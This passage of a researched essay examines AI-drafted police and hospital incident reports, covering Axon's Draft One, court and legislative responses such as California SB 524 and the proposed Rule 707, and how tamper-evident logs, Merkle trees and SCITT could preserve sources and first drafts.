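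Axon had explained this openly to its customers. In a recorded discussion, a product manager said the company did not store the draft because it didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers" and for attorneys' offices. He added that nobody would have to worry about extra copies. A colleague compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to keep every version of a typed report.

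The comparison with an officer's own discarded drafts has some force, because a duty to keep every deleted sentence would make honest officers reluctant to revise. But those drafts record one witness changing their mind. As EFF argues, Draft One involves two parties, the officer and the software, and the court has an interest in knowing which of them wrote what. The point about disclosure is harder to defend, because the people who would receive the draft include defence lawyers, who would use it to test whether the report is right.

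Departments also struggled to identify which reports the tool had helped write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure sentence in each one and could search for it.

Axon has since added a setting that saves the draft as the officer first saw it and marks it as AI-generated, according to its guide as revised in May 2026. The company had announced the setting for December 2025 to help departments comply with new legislation. The setting is off by default and available only to law enforcement in the United States. Departments can also run a report on all their officers' use of the tool, a feature that EFF had not found in the manuals.

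The setting does not save the versions between the first draft and the final report. That is a fairly small loss, because comparing the two shows the net result of the edits. The software also does not store what the officer typed or dictated before the model wrote the draft, which is a bigger gap, although the audit trail shows that the officer added something. If the draft mentions a knife that nobody mentions on the recording, the saved draft would look the same whether the officer saw the knife and typed it in or the model invented it.

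### What a court loses without the draft

The source for a police report often survives, unlike the source for the pump report. A court that has the video can check a signed report against it, but without the first draft, the court cannot tell how an error got in.

In a fictional example, an officer stops a man outside a shop and tells him the manager saw him leave with a jacket he hadn't paid for. The man says "yeah" twice while the officer is talking, as people do to show they are listening. The signed report reads "He admitted taking the jacket." The defence plays the recording, and everyone agrees that he didn't admit anything.

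| First draft | Signed report | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| "He admitted taking the jacket" | The same | The model misread "yeah", and the officer missed it |
| "He said 'yeah' while I was speaking" | "He admitted taking the jacket" | The officer replaced a correct sentence with a false one |
| No mention of his reply | "He admitted taking the jacket" | The officer added the claim |

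If nobody kept the draft, these three histories leave identical evidence. The officer can blame the software, sincerely or not, and the prosecutor can't disprove it. An honest officer also can't prove that the false sentence came from the model.

The defence could use the draft to decide what to ask the officer about a change, though the draft would not show whether the change was deliberate. An officer might replace the correct sentence because they sincerely remember an admission. A supervisor could also compare many drafts with the signed reports and find patterns that nobody could find from the signed reports alone. An officer who changed "yeah" to "admitted" once may have made a mistake, but one who did so in 20 cases, always to the suspect's disadvantage, would have more to explain.

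A defence expert might try to reconstruct the missing draft by running the software again on the same audio. If ten new drafts all contain "admitted", the model probably wrote it the first time as well. If none does, that is only weak evidence that the officer added it, because models vary their wording from run to run, Axon may have replaced the model since, and the expert doesn't know what the officer typed in. With the original draft, the expert could run a more useful test of whether the model gives a different account of the same event on a second run. If it writes "admitted" in half of its drafts, a court should give the word very little weight.

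### One sentence and some pictures

In November 2025, US District Judge Sara Ellis criticised immigration agents for using ChatGPT to write reports on their use of force during an enforcement campaign in the Chicago area. Her criticism appeared in a two-sentence footnote in a 223-page opinion, as Lauer (2025) describes in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*. She had seen body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT for a narrative based on a brief sentence of description and several images. She wrote that the practice undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports."

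She had found discrepancies between the official accounts and the footage, but the word "may" leaves open whether ChatGPT caused them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1299* dates the footage to 3 October and identifies the man as a Border Patrol agent. Its summary refers to multiple AI-assisted reports that conflicted with video, a stronger claim than the one Lauer attributes to the footnote.

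This was much riskier than Draft One's method of working from a transcript, which contains a good deal of what happened in an encounter. A single sentence contains almost none of it, so the model would have to supply most of a long narrative. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Lauer that an officer who does this is "begging it to make up facts".

Use-of-force reports are especially vulnerable because courts judge force largely from the officer's perspective, asking whether it was objectively reasonable given the situation the officer faced. A model trained on many such reports could easily add that the officer feared for his safety. Video can rarely disprove a false account of what someone was thinking, even when it can disprove one of who threw a bottle.

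The court knew what the agent had given ChatGPT only because his camera was still recording. In an ordinary case, nobody would have footage of the prompt.

### The Derbyshire investigation

The English case so far consists of allegations. In June 2026, Derbyshire Police announced that they were investigating one of their officers for perverting the course of justice, over the alleged use of AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". According to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026), the force had taken the officer off frontline duties and had made no arrests. The Crown Prosecution Service was contacting defence teams and courts about cases that might be affected. Cedar News' *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in October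 that the officer had since been suspended and the investigation was continuing.

The force has not explained what the material was. "Create" could mean that the officer invented a witness's words, or that a model rewrote a genuine statement and the officer presented the result as the original. Presenting a rewritten statement might be careless rather than dishonest. If the officer says that a model only tidied real notes, investigators will need those notes, or at least the prompts, to check that claim.

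A week before the announcement, Alex Murray, who heads the national PoliceAI centre, warned that several forces had been using AI to draft court statements and had been told to stop because of doubts about reliability. He knew of no prosecution that had collapsed as a result. Police Professional also reports that, in an earlier case in the West Midlands, Microsoft's Copilot generated false references to crowd trouble that police used to justify banning a football club's fans.

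### What California requires

California's SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, deals directly with the missing draft. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, adds section 13663 to the state's Penal Code. The law covers state and local police, so it would not have applied to the federal agents in Chicago.

Each agency must have a policy that requires an AI-assisted report to name every AI program used and to include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer who prepared the report must sign to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct. This requirement is stricter than Axon's default statement, in which the officer affirms only that they believe the report accurately represents their recollection.

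The law defines the first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The agency must keep this draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio footage, if any, went into the report. The law contains no rule on when the defence may see the draft, so access presumably depends on the ordinary disclosure rules.

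One sentence protects officers by providing that a draft made with AI, other than the official report, "shall not constitute an officer's statement". A lawyer therefore cannot treat the AI's wording as something the officer said. This is fair, because an officer who corrects a false draft should not be accused of contradicting themselves. A lawyer can presumably still ask why the officer replaced a sentence that matched the recording.

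The rule has become more important in federal courts too. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) described an amendment to Rule 801(d)(1)(A) that would make any testifying witness's earlier contradictory statements admissible, and expected it to take effect on 1 December 2026 if it received the final approvals. Federal courts have no equivalent of California's sentence, so lawyers there could argue over whether an officer adopted a draft by inserting it into a report.

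The law does not require agencies to keep the officer's typed additions or the instructions to the model. It also may not cover an officer who types rough notes and asks a chatbot to tidy them, because its definition of AI covers systems that draft from camera footage or from an officer's dictated report. The first-hand note can be lost when a chatbot tidies it.

Compliance also depends on how a department sets up its software. A California department that uses Draft One has to turn on draft retention. But a second setting, if enabled, deletes drafts along with the recordings they came from, which may happen years before the report itself expires. Axon warns departments not to use the second setting if they must keep reports longer than footage.

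Utah's law, also from 2025, is narrower. It requires AI-assisted reports to carry a label and officers to certify that they have checked the text for accuracy. The label is of some use to the defence because it shows that a model was involved, but it doesn't show which sentences to doubt. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse all police narratives produced with AI. They left room to reconsider as the products improve, according to EFF.

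### Personal knowledge and hearsay

In US federal courts, an ordinary witness may testify only about matters they have personal knowledge of. An officer who remembers the stop can describe it, regardless of who wrote the report. If the officer remembers little a year later, a lawyer may show them the report to refresh their memory. If this fails, the court may let the lawyer read the report aloud as a recorded recollection, provided that the officer made or adopted it while the events were fresh in their memory and that it accurately reflects what they knew. The officer's signature is good evidence that they adopted the text, but weaker evidence that each sentence reflects what they knew, especially if a language model supplied some of the sentences.

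A report is also hearsay if someone uses it to prove its contents are true, because its author made the statement outside court. The business-records exception admits records that an organisation makes routinely, at or near the time of the event, from information supplied by someone with knowledge of it. An opponent can still keep a record out by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. In criminal trials, separate limits on admitting police observations generally stop prosecutors from using a report in place of the officer's testimony.

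The exception therefore matters more for hospital and factory records in civil cases. The pump report would probably qualify, since the hospital makes such reports routinely and the nurse had first-hand knowledge. Yet the word "prescribed" came from the model, not from anyone with first-hand knowledge. Under the rule, the party who objects to the report must show this, and has very little evidence to use once the hospital has deleted the dictation.

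The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks hearsay rules probably don't apply to a model's own output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine. It instead proposed Rule 707, which would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and that output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, as expert testimony must.

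Public comments on the proposal were mixed, and many people thought "machine-generated" evidence was too broad a category. In May 2026, the committee redrafted the rule to cover only AI and to require an expert in all but exceptional circumstances, but recommended no action for the time being. The committee above it agreed in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date the rule could take effect more than three years away. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was describing officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

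Even if the rule passed, it would probably not cover most AI-drafted police reports, because a statement like "he walked towards the car" does not resemble an expert's opinion in the way a facial-recognition match does. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a broader solution in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that a witness could not repeat what a chatbot had concluded unless an exception applied. It seems a court would then have to decide which statements in a police report are the officer's and which are the model's, and it would need the first draft to do so.

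### Cases that never reach a trial

Rules of evidence help only defendants whose cases get far enough for a court to apply them. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson argues that reports have much of their influence earlier. He points out that a report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges, judges to decide whether to detain someone before trial, and both sides to negotiate a guilty plea. He worries most about misdemeanours and minor felonies, which get little further investigation.

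He uses "generative suspicion" to mean that the grounds for suspecting someone would come partly from a model's predictions about what such a report usually contains. The law has traditionally relied on an officer's own account of specific facts. Draft One's design makes the concern plausible, because the officer enters the incident type and charge level before the model writes the draft. If the officer enters theft, the model might describe ambiguous behaviour as theft. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

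By default, Axon blocks Draft One for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest, although departments can lift either restriction. This limits the damage a single error can do, but it also steers the tool towards minor cases, where, by Ferguson's argument, a false sentence is least likely to be read by a lawyer who has time to watch the video.

The main police argument for the tools is that they save time. Departments are short of staff, and Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026) cites Axon's claim that Draft One halves report-writing time. Axon also argues that officers are safer if they spend less time looking at a screen while on patrol. Accuracy is another reasonable argument, since a transcript may preserve a witness's exact words better than an officer who writes from memory at the end of a shift. Reports written entirely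 by people also contain errors and biases, as the head of California's public defenders' association acknowledged when supporting SB 524.

The claims about time saved are hard to reconcile. Axon (2025) said in a newsletter that the tool saves up to 15 hours a week. If it halves writing time, an officer would have to spend 30 hours a week on reports to save that much. Axon's product brochure gives a more modest example of an hour saved per shift.

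Independent results are less encouraging. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months, found that it saved no time and dropped it. EFF found that other departments praised the tool, but that results varied even among officers in the same department. An officer who reviews a draft properly has to compare it with the recording, so a large time saving might be a sign that the officer skipped this step.

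None of these results measures accuracy. Departments that keep first drafts could now measure it by comparing the recording, the draft and the signed report in a random sample of cases. This would show how many errors the model makes and how many of them officers catch, which nobody could count while Draft One discarded its drafts.

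## How tamper-evident logs work and what they cannot prove

A saved first draft is good evidence only if nobody could have changed it afterwards without being noticed. An ordinary audit trail offers limited assurance of this because it is usually a database table, and an administrator who can alter a draft can often alter the trail too. A *tamper-evident log* lets outsiders detect whether someone has later changed, deleted or reordered its entries, but it can't prevent these changes.

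### Hashes and hash chains

A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A hospital that stores a report's hash somewhere safe today can therefore check next year whether the file has changed.

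A *hash chain* extends this protection to a whole log by including each hash in the calculation of the next:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ entry i)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end, so each hash depends on every earlier entry.

A toy version of a tamper-evident log uses the remainder after dividing by 97 instead of SHA-256, so readers can check it on a calculator. An infusion pump logs an alarm at 02:50, a rate of 12 and a stop at 03:10, which become the numbers 250, 12 and 310. Someone later changes the rate to 02.

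| Entry | Original number | Hash | Number after the change | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alarm at 02:50 | 250 | 56 | 250 | 56 |
| 2. Rate of 12, changed to 02 | 5612 | 83 | 5602 | 73 |
| 3. Stop at 03:10 | 83310 | 84 | 73310 | 75 |

The number 5612 is the first hash, 56, followed by the rate, 12. If the forger changes only the rate, the stored hash of 83 no longer matches the second entry. If the forger then replaces 83 with 73, the third entry's hash no longer matches. The forger has to recalculate every hash from the second entry onward, which changes the last hash from 84 to 75. Anyone who wrote down 84 beforehand will notice the change.

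There are only 97 possible results, so a forger could soon find a false entry that leaves the last hash at 84. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, which makes such a search infeasible.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check because, to prove that one entry belongs to a chain, the operator has to supply a hash for every later entry. In a chain of a million entries, that means half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach give a figure of 800 megabytes in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their design, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed about 3 kilobytes.

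In a *Merkle tree*, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash is left. This last hash, the *root*, depends on every entry in the log. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines such a tree for public logs of website certificates, the files that browsers use to verify a site's identity. Before hashing, the operator puts one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

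Suppose a log has eight entries and a lawyer wants proof that it contains entry 3. The operator supplies three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The lawyer hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. The three supplied hashes are called an *inclusion proof*. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

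A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added to a log since an earlier date. Suppose the lawyer noted the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The operator supplies one hash that covers entries 5 to 8. The lawyer combines it with the old root, and the result should match the new root. If the operator has changed any of the first four entries, it has no practical way to find a hash that produces the new root. Other log sizes can need more hashes, but by Laurie and colleagues' formula, a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

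Both proofs consist of hashes, apart from the entry being checked, so an outside auditor can confirm, without reading any patient's information, that a hospital has not rewritten its log.

### Signatures, timestamps and witnesses

Hashes don't show who produced a log or when. To help show who produced it, the operator can add a *digital signature*, which it makes with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An operator that signs each new root can't easily deny having issued it. But a signature only shows that someone used the key, and on a shared ward computer that might not be the person named in the log.

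The operator can get the time from an outside timestamping authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes the process. The operator sends the hash of a document, and the authority returns a signed token that contains the hash and the time. The authority never sees the document, and the token doesn't identify who asked for it.

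The token proves that the document existed before the stated time. This exposes backdating, since a report written on Friday cannot get a token from Monday. The token doesn't show when the event happened, or even when someone wrote the text, because anyone can have an old text stamped today. A token from 07:00 would show that the pump report existed by then but would be no evidence that the alarm sounded at 02:50.

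The log also needs a *witness*, an outsider who keeps copies of the signed roots and demands consistency proofs. Crosby and Wallach don't trust the operator, so their design depends on such auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. They suggest that accounting firms could do this for their corporate clients. The auditors can check roots at random, as long as the operator can't predict which ones they will skip. If the operator knows that nobody will ever check a root, it can change the entries behind that root without being detected. A log that a hospital buys is therefore not tamper-evident if the hospital never gives a root to anyone outside.

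### How an operator can still cheat

An operator with full control of a log can recalculate a million hashes in seconds. The recalculated toy chain of 56, 73 and 75 is just as consistent as the original, so only a copy of the old hash held by someone else can reveal the change. A timestamp token can serve as that copy if the operator can't destroy it.

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a logging scheme for a machine that can contact a trusted computer only occasionally. The two share a secret key at the start. The machine authenticates each entry with the current key, then hashes that key to get the next one and erases the old one. Because nobody can reverse the hash, an intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work out the earlier ones. The intruder can delete old entries but can't forge replacements,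 and the trusted computer will discover the gap at the next contact. The scheme works well against a break-in, but it would not work against an owner who had copied the first key before the machine erased it.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that their method can't stop intruders who control a machine from making it log whatever they want. Cryptography also can't prevent log entries from being deleted. Preventing deletion requires something physical, such as a paper printout or a disc that a computer can write to only once.

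Cutting off the end of a log is harder to notice than changing the middle, because the first 900 entries of a 1,000-entry chain are themselves a valid chain. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine writes a closing entry, so a log without one is suspect. An incident log may never close, but a witness who holds a root covering the deleted entries can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce. This doesn't protect entries added since the last root was sent out, so if a hospital sends one every night, someone could still remove that day's entries undetected.

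An operator could also keep two logs, each with valid proofs, and show one to the inspector and the other to the family's lawyer. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't rule this out by itself, and that readers therefore have to trust the operator to some extent. To guard against it, readers can compare the roots they have received, or the operator can publish each root where everyone can see it. Crosby and Wallach mention a newspaper as one such place. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record one another's current hashes in their own logs, which two hospitals could do every hour with very little effort.

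The most difficult case is an event that nobody logs, because there is no hash to check. For website certificates, browsers can partly solve this by refusing any certificate that is missing from the public logs, which gives issuers a strong reason to log them all. A court could likewise refuse any police report without proof of logging. But this only works for documents that someone will later need to present, and nobody needs to present a record of a near miss that hospital staff would prefer not to report. An independent count helps more in that case. If a pump has counted 14 alarms and the ward's log contains 13, someone can ask about the missing one.

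| What the operator does | Why the log still looks valid | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds the whole chain | The new hashes all fit together | An earlier root held by a witness, or a timestamp token |
| Cuts off the end | A shortened chain is still a chain | A closing entry, or a witness with a later root |
| Shows readers different versions | Each version has its own valid proofs | Readers who compare roots, or one published root |
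| Never logs the event | There is nothing to check | Refusal of unlogged documents, or a separate count of events |
| Logs a false statement | The log protects it like any other entry | Nothing in the log; only comparison with other evidence |

### Registering statements with an outside service

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been turning these parts into a general system called SCITT, for "supply chain integrity, transparency and trust". In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe its main roles. An *issuer* signs a statement about, for example, the result of a security test on a piece of software. A *transparency service* checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a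 signed *receipt*. Anyone can check the receipt later without contacting the service. Birkholz and colleagues compare the procedure to having a document notarised.

The design would suit incident records in several ways. An issuer can register the hash of a document instead of its text, so a hospital would not have to hand over patient data. Statements about the same thing share an identifier, which could be an incident number, so readers can find them all. An issuer who discovers a mistake registers a new statement under that identifier, and the old one stays in the log. However, the order of the log may not match the order in which statements were signed, because the service records only when each one arrived.

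Birkholz and colleagues also note that a receipt has limited value, because "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer". Issuers can make false statements, deliberately or by accident, and can choose which statements to register. The system makes issuers accountable for the statements they register, but it does not check whether those statements are true.

According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, the architecture became a proposed standard, the first formal stage, only in June 2026. A companion document on how programs communicate with the service was still with the editors in late November, and the IETF's steering group was due to consider one format for receipts on 17 December. The page lists 39 related documents, more than a dozen of which concern records of what AI agents do. Nearly all are drafts by individuals, which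 anyone may submit, so they show interest in the subject rather than adoption. None of their titles mentions clinical notes, incident reports or police reports.

The logs for website certificates have run on the public internet for years and are the best evidence that the approach works at scale. Estonia announced in 2016 that it would use a hash-based service from Guardtime to protect its national patient records. In 2017, Google DeepMind announced plans for a Merkle-tree log of how its software used British hospital data. Both projects were meant to show whether someone had altered stored data or looked at it without permission, not whether a note matched what the patient had said.

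### Sealing a text after the rewrite

If an organisation hashes a text after a model has rewritten it, the hash protects only the rewrite. Suppose the hospital had hashed the pump report when the nurse signed it at 07:00, obtained a timestamp and sent the root to an outside witness. A year later every check would succeed, even though the nurse had originally said "about ten to three" and had not mentioned a prescription.

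Sealing the report might even make matters worse. If the report conflicts with the pump's own log, an investigator who might otherwise have suspected that someone had edited the report can rule that out, and may blame the pump's clock or the nurse's memory instead. A lawyer could also describe the report to a jury as "cryptographically verified", and the jurors would probably take this to mean that its contents were true.

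More cryptography after the rewrite can't show whether it preserved the meaning, because a hash depends only on bytes. "About ten to three" and "02:50" have different hashes, as do two copies of a recording in different audio formats. Someone has to compare the rewrite with its source, which is possible only if the source still exists. The organisation should therefore seal the source before a model processes it.

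Sealing the source shows only that a recording has not changed since the device hashed it. The nurse may have misread the display, or someone could have played a fake recording into the microphone. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user can insert "garbage" into their log, and promise only that nobody can hide or change an entry afterwards undetected. Still, a nurse's mistaken observation is itself evidence, and investigators know how to question a witness, but they would find it much harder to question a word that came from a model.

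### What a linked record would contain

An organisation that wants to trace such a word needs to keep every stage between the source and the signed text, and to link the stages by their hashes. For the pump report, the linked record might look like this:

| Entry | Time | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recording starts | 03:10 | The device, the user and a running number |
| 2. Source | 03:11 | The hash of the audio file, which the phone calculates before uploading it |
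| 3. Model input | 03:11 | The transcript, any chart data the model received, the instructions and template, the model's name and version, and its settings |
| 4. First draft | 03:12 | The text exactly as the model produced it |
| 5. Edits | 06:58 | Each change with the old and new words and the person who made it; here, none |
| 6. Sign-off | 07:00 | The final text, the nurse's signature and its meaning, and whether she played the recording |
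| 7. Correction | A year later | The investigator's finding that "prescribed" is not in the dictation, with the reason and date |

Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry and of any file it refers to. Large or confidential files can stay in the hospital's ordinary storage because the log only stores their hashes. The hospital would add the entries to a Merkle tree, have the root timestamped every hour, and send it to a witness, perhaps a neighbouring hospital.

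The first entry helps investigators detect selective recording. A nurse who dislikes her first account might delete it and dictate another, but the phone logs a running number before she starts to speak, so a missing recording leaves a gap in the numbers. An investigator can ask about the gap, though it may have an innocent explanation, such as a phone call that interrupted her.

With this record, the investigator first hashes the stored audio and compares the result with entry 2. A match, along with the inclusion proof and the timestamp, shows that this is the recording from that night. The investigator then finds the word "prescribed" in the first draft but not in the audio, so the nurse didn't say or type it. If the chart data in entry 3 include an order for 2 millilitres an hour, the model took the word from there. The statement may then be true, but it isn't the nurse's observation.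 If the chart data include no such order, the model invented the word.

Without entry 3, nobody could tell those two explanations apart. California's law on police reports leaves this gap, and the American rules for electronic drug records can leave it too.

The separate transcript also shows where an error arose. If the transcript says "about ten to three" and the draft says "ten to three", the language model removed "about". If "about" is missing from the transcript too, the speech recognition dropped it. The vendor would need to know which, because the two faults have different fixes.

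Entry 7 does not change entry 6. A reader who opens the signed report on its own could still miss the correction, so the hospital's software should always display the two together, but the cryptography can't ensure that it does.

None of this makes the report more accurate when it is written. The nurse could still sign the same flawed text, and all seven log entries would be intact. The linked record only makes it possible to find and explain the error later, and someone has to listen to the recording to do so.

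### The cost of keeping sources

Storing audio and hashes from medical consultations takes little space. At a modest quality of 32 kilobits per second, the audio of a 15-minute consultation takes up 3.6 megabytes. A doctor with 20 consultations on each of 220 working days would produce about 16 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary phone. The hashes for six entries per consultation would add less than one megabyte a year. Logging also needs little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or about 150 million a day.

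Privacy is a much stronger objection. Under European data protection law, organisations may not keep personal data longer than they need it. A recording of a consultation contains a lot that has no place in a medical record, such as a patient's remarks about a neighbour or a relative's voice in the background. Patients may also say less if they know the hospital will keep the recording for ten years. A hospital that deletes audio after 30 days might have good reasons.

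Deleting the audio leaves its hash in the log, but nobody can recover the sound from the hash. If a copy turns up on the nurse's phone or in the vendor's backup, an investigator can use the hash to confirm that it matches the original. Short texts need more care, because anyone who suspects that an entry reads "allergy: penicillin" can hash those words and see whether the result matches. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text.

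Deleting entries from the log itself would normally look like tampering. Crosby and Wallach avoided this by attaching labels to the tree. A hospital could label each entry with an expiry date, and each branch with the latest expiry date of the entries below it. When it removes a branch, it keeps the branch's hash and date. If that date has passed, an auditor knows that everything in the branch was due for deletion. The proof covers only the labels, so the auditor couldn't tell from it that a court had meanwhile ordered the hospital to keep one of the entries.

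A reasonable compromise would be to delete most audio on a fixed schedule, after the period in which most complaints arrive, and to keep it longer whenever someone reports an incident or questions a note. The hospital could also keep a small random sample, with the patients' agreement, to check the software. However, people often discover an error after the audio would have been deleted, and thirty days would not have been long enough for the pump report.

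The prospect of litigation gives an organisation reasons both to keep sources and drafts and not to keep them. If it keeps them, it may have to hand them to the other side, which is the "headache" that Axon's product manager wanted to spare police departments. Drafts will contain embarrassing errors, and a lawyer can use even those that staff later corrected to make a witness look careless. Staff who know this may dictate more guardedly, which would harm incident reporting.

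But deletion carries legal risks too. In the United States, a party that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence and must stop routine deletion. A tamper-evident log would show whether a file was deleted on schedule or the day after a complaint arrived. The kept material can also help the person who signed, because it could prove that the nurse didn't write "prescribed" or that a police officer didn't write "admitted".

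Recording the model's version is difficult for the many organisations that use a model running on a vendor's computers, because the vendor may change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without changing the name. Two log entries with the same product name could then refer to systems that behave differently. Organisations can require vendors, by contract, to give each change a dated version. They can also run the same twenty test dictations every week and log the results. A sudden change in the drafts suggests that the vendor has changed something, but small differences prove little because models vary their wording anyway. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can record the version more easily, by hashing the model file.

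Because of this variation in wording, an investigator could not reliably recreate the draft even with the exact version number. An organisation that can keep only one thing besides the source should keep the first draft.

Hash functions also become less secure over time. Adams and colleagues used SHA-1 and MD5 as examples in 2001, and researchers have since found ways to create pairs of files that share a hash under each of them. Some safety records have to last for decades, so organisations will need to seal old files again with newer functions before the old ones fail. They can do this properly only for files they still have, because the new hash has to be calculated from the original file.

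### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it does not require the logs to be tamper-evident. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system both after its sale and in use. The article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

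The article does not require a vendor to keep a dictation, a first draft or a history of edits, or to make the log tamper-evident. A vendor could probably comply by logging that a user requested a draft at 03:11 and that the system produced one.

Many drafting tools may not count as high-risk. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses by field, and the law enforcement uses include tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence. A tool that writes up evidence does not obviously fit that description. The Act also exempts some systems in the listed fields if they only improve work that a person has already completed. This exemption seems to cover software that tidies a nurse's or an officer's own note, although tidying can destroy the original. An AI scribe could be high-risk by another route, if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale.

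The logging duty does not apply yet. It starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. Its preamble cites delays in preparing the technical standards that vendors need to comply. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas considers the new timetable the most important change in practice in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

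*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the regulation moves industrial machinery to a "sectoral approach" to avoid overlapping rules. Any duty to log what AI does inside a factory machine will therefore have to come mainly from the machinery rules.

Where the Act does apply, the logs may not last long enough. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires vendors to keep logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The investigator of the pump incident arrived after a year. A hospital that wants its vendor to keep sources and first drafts for that long will have to put that in the contract.
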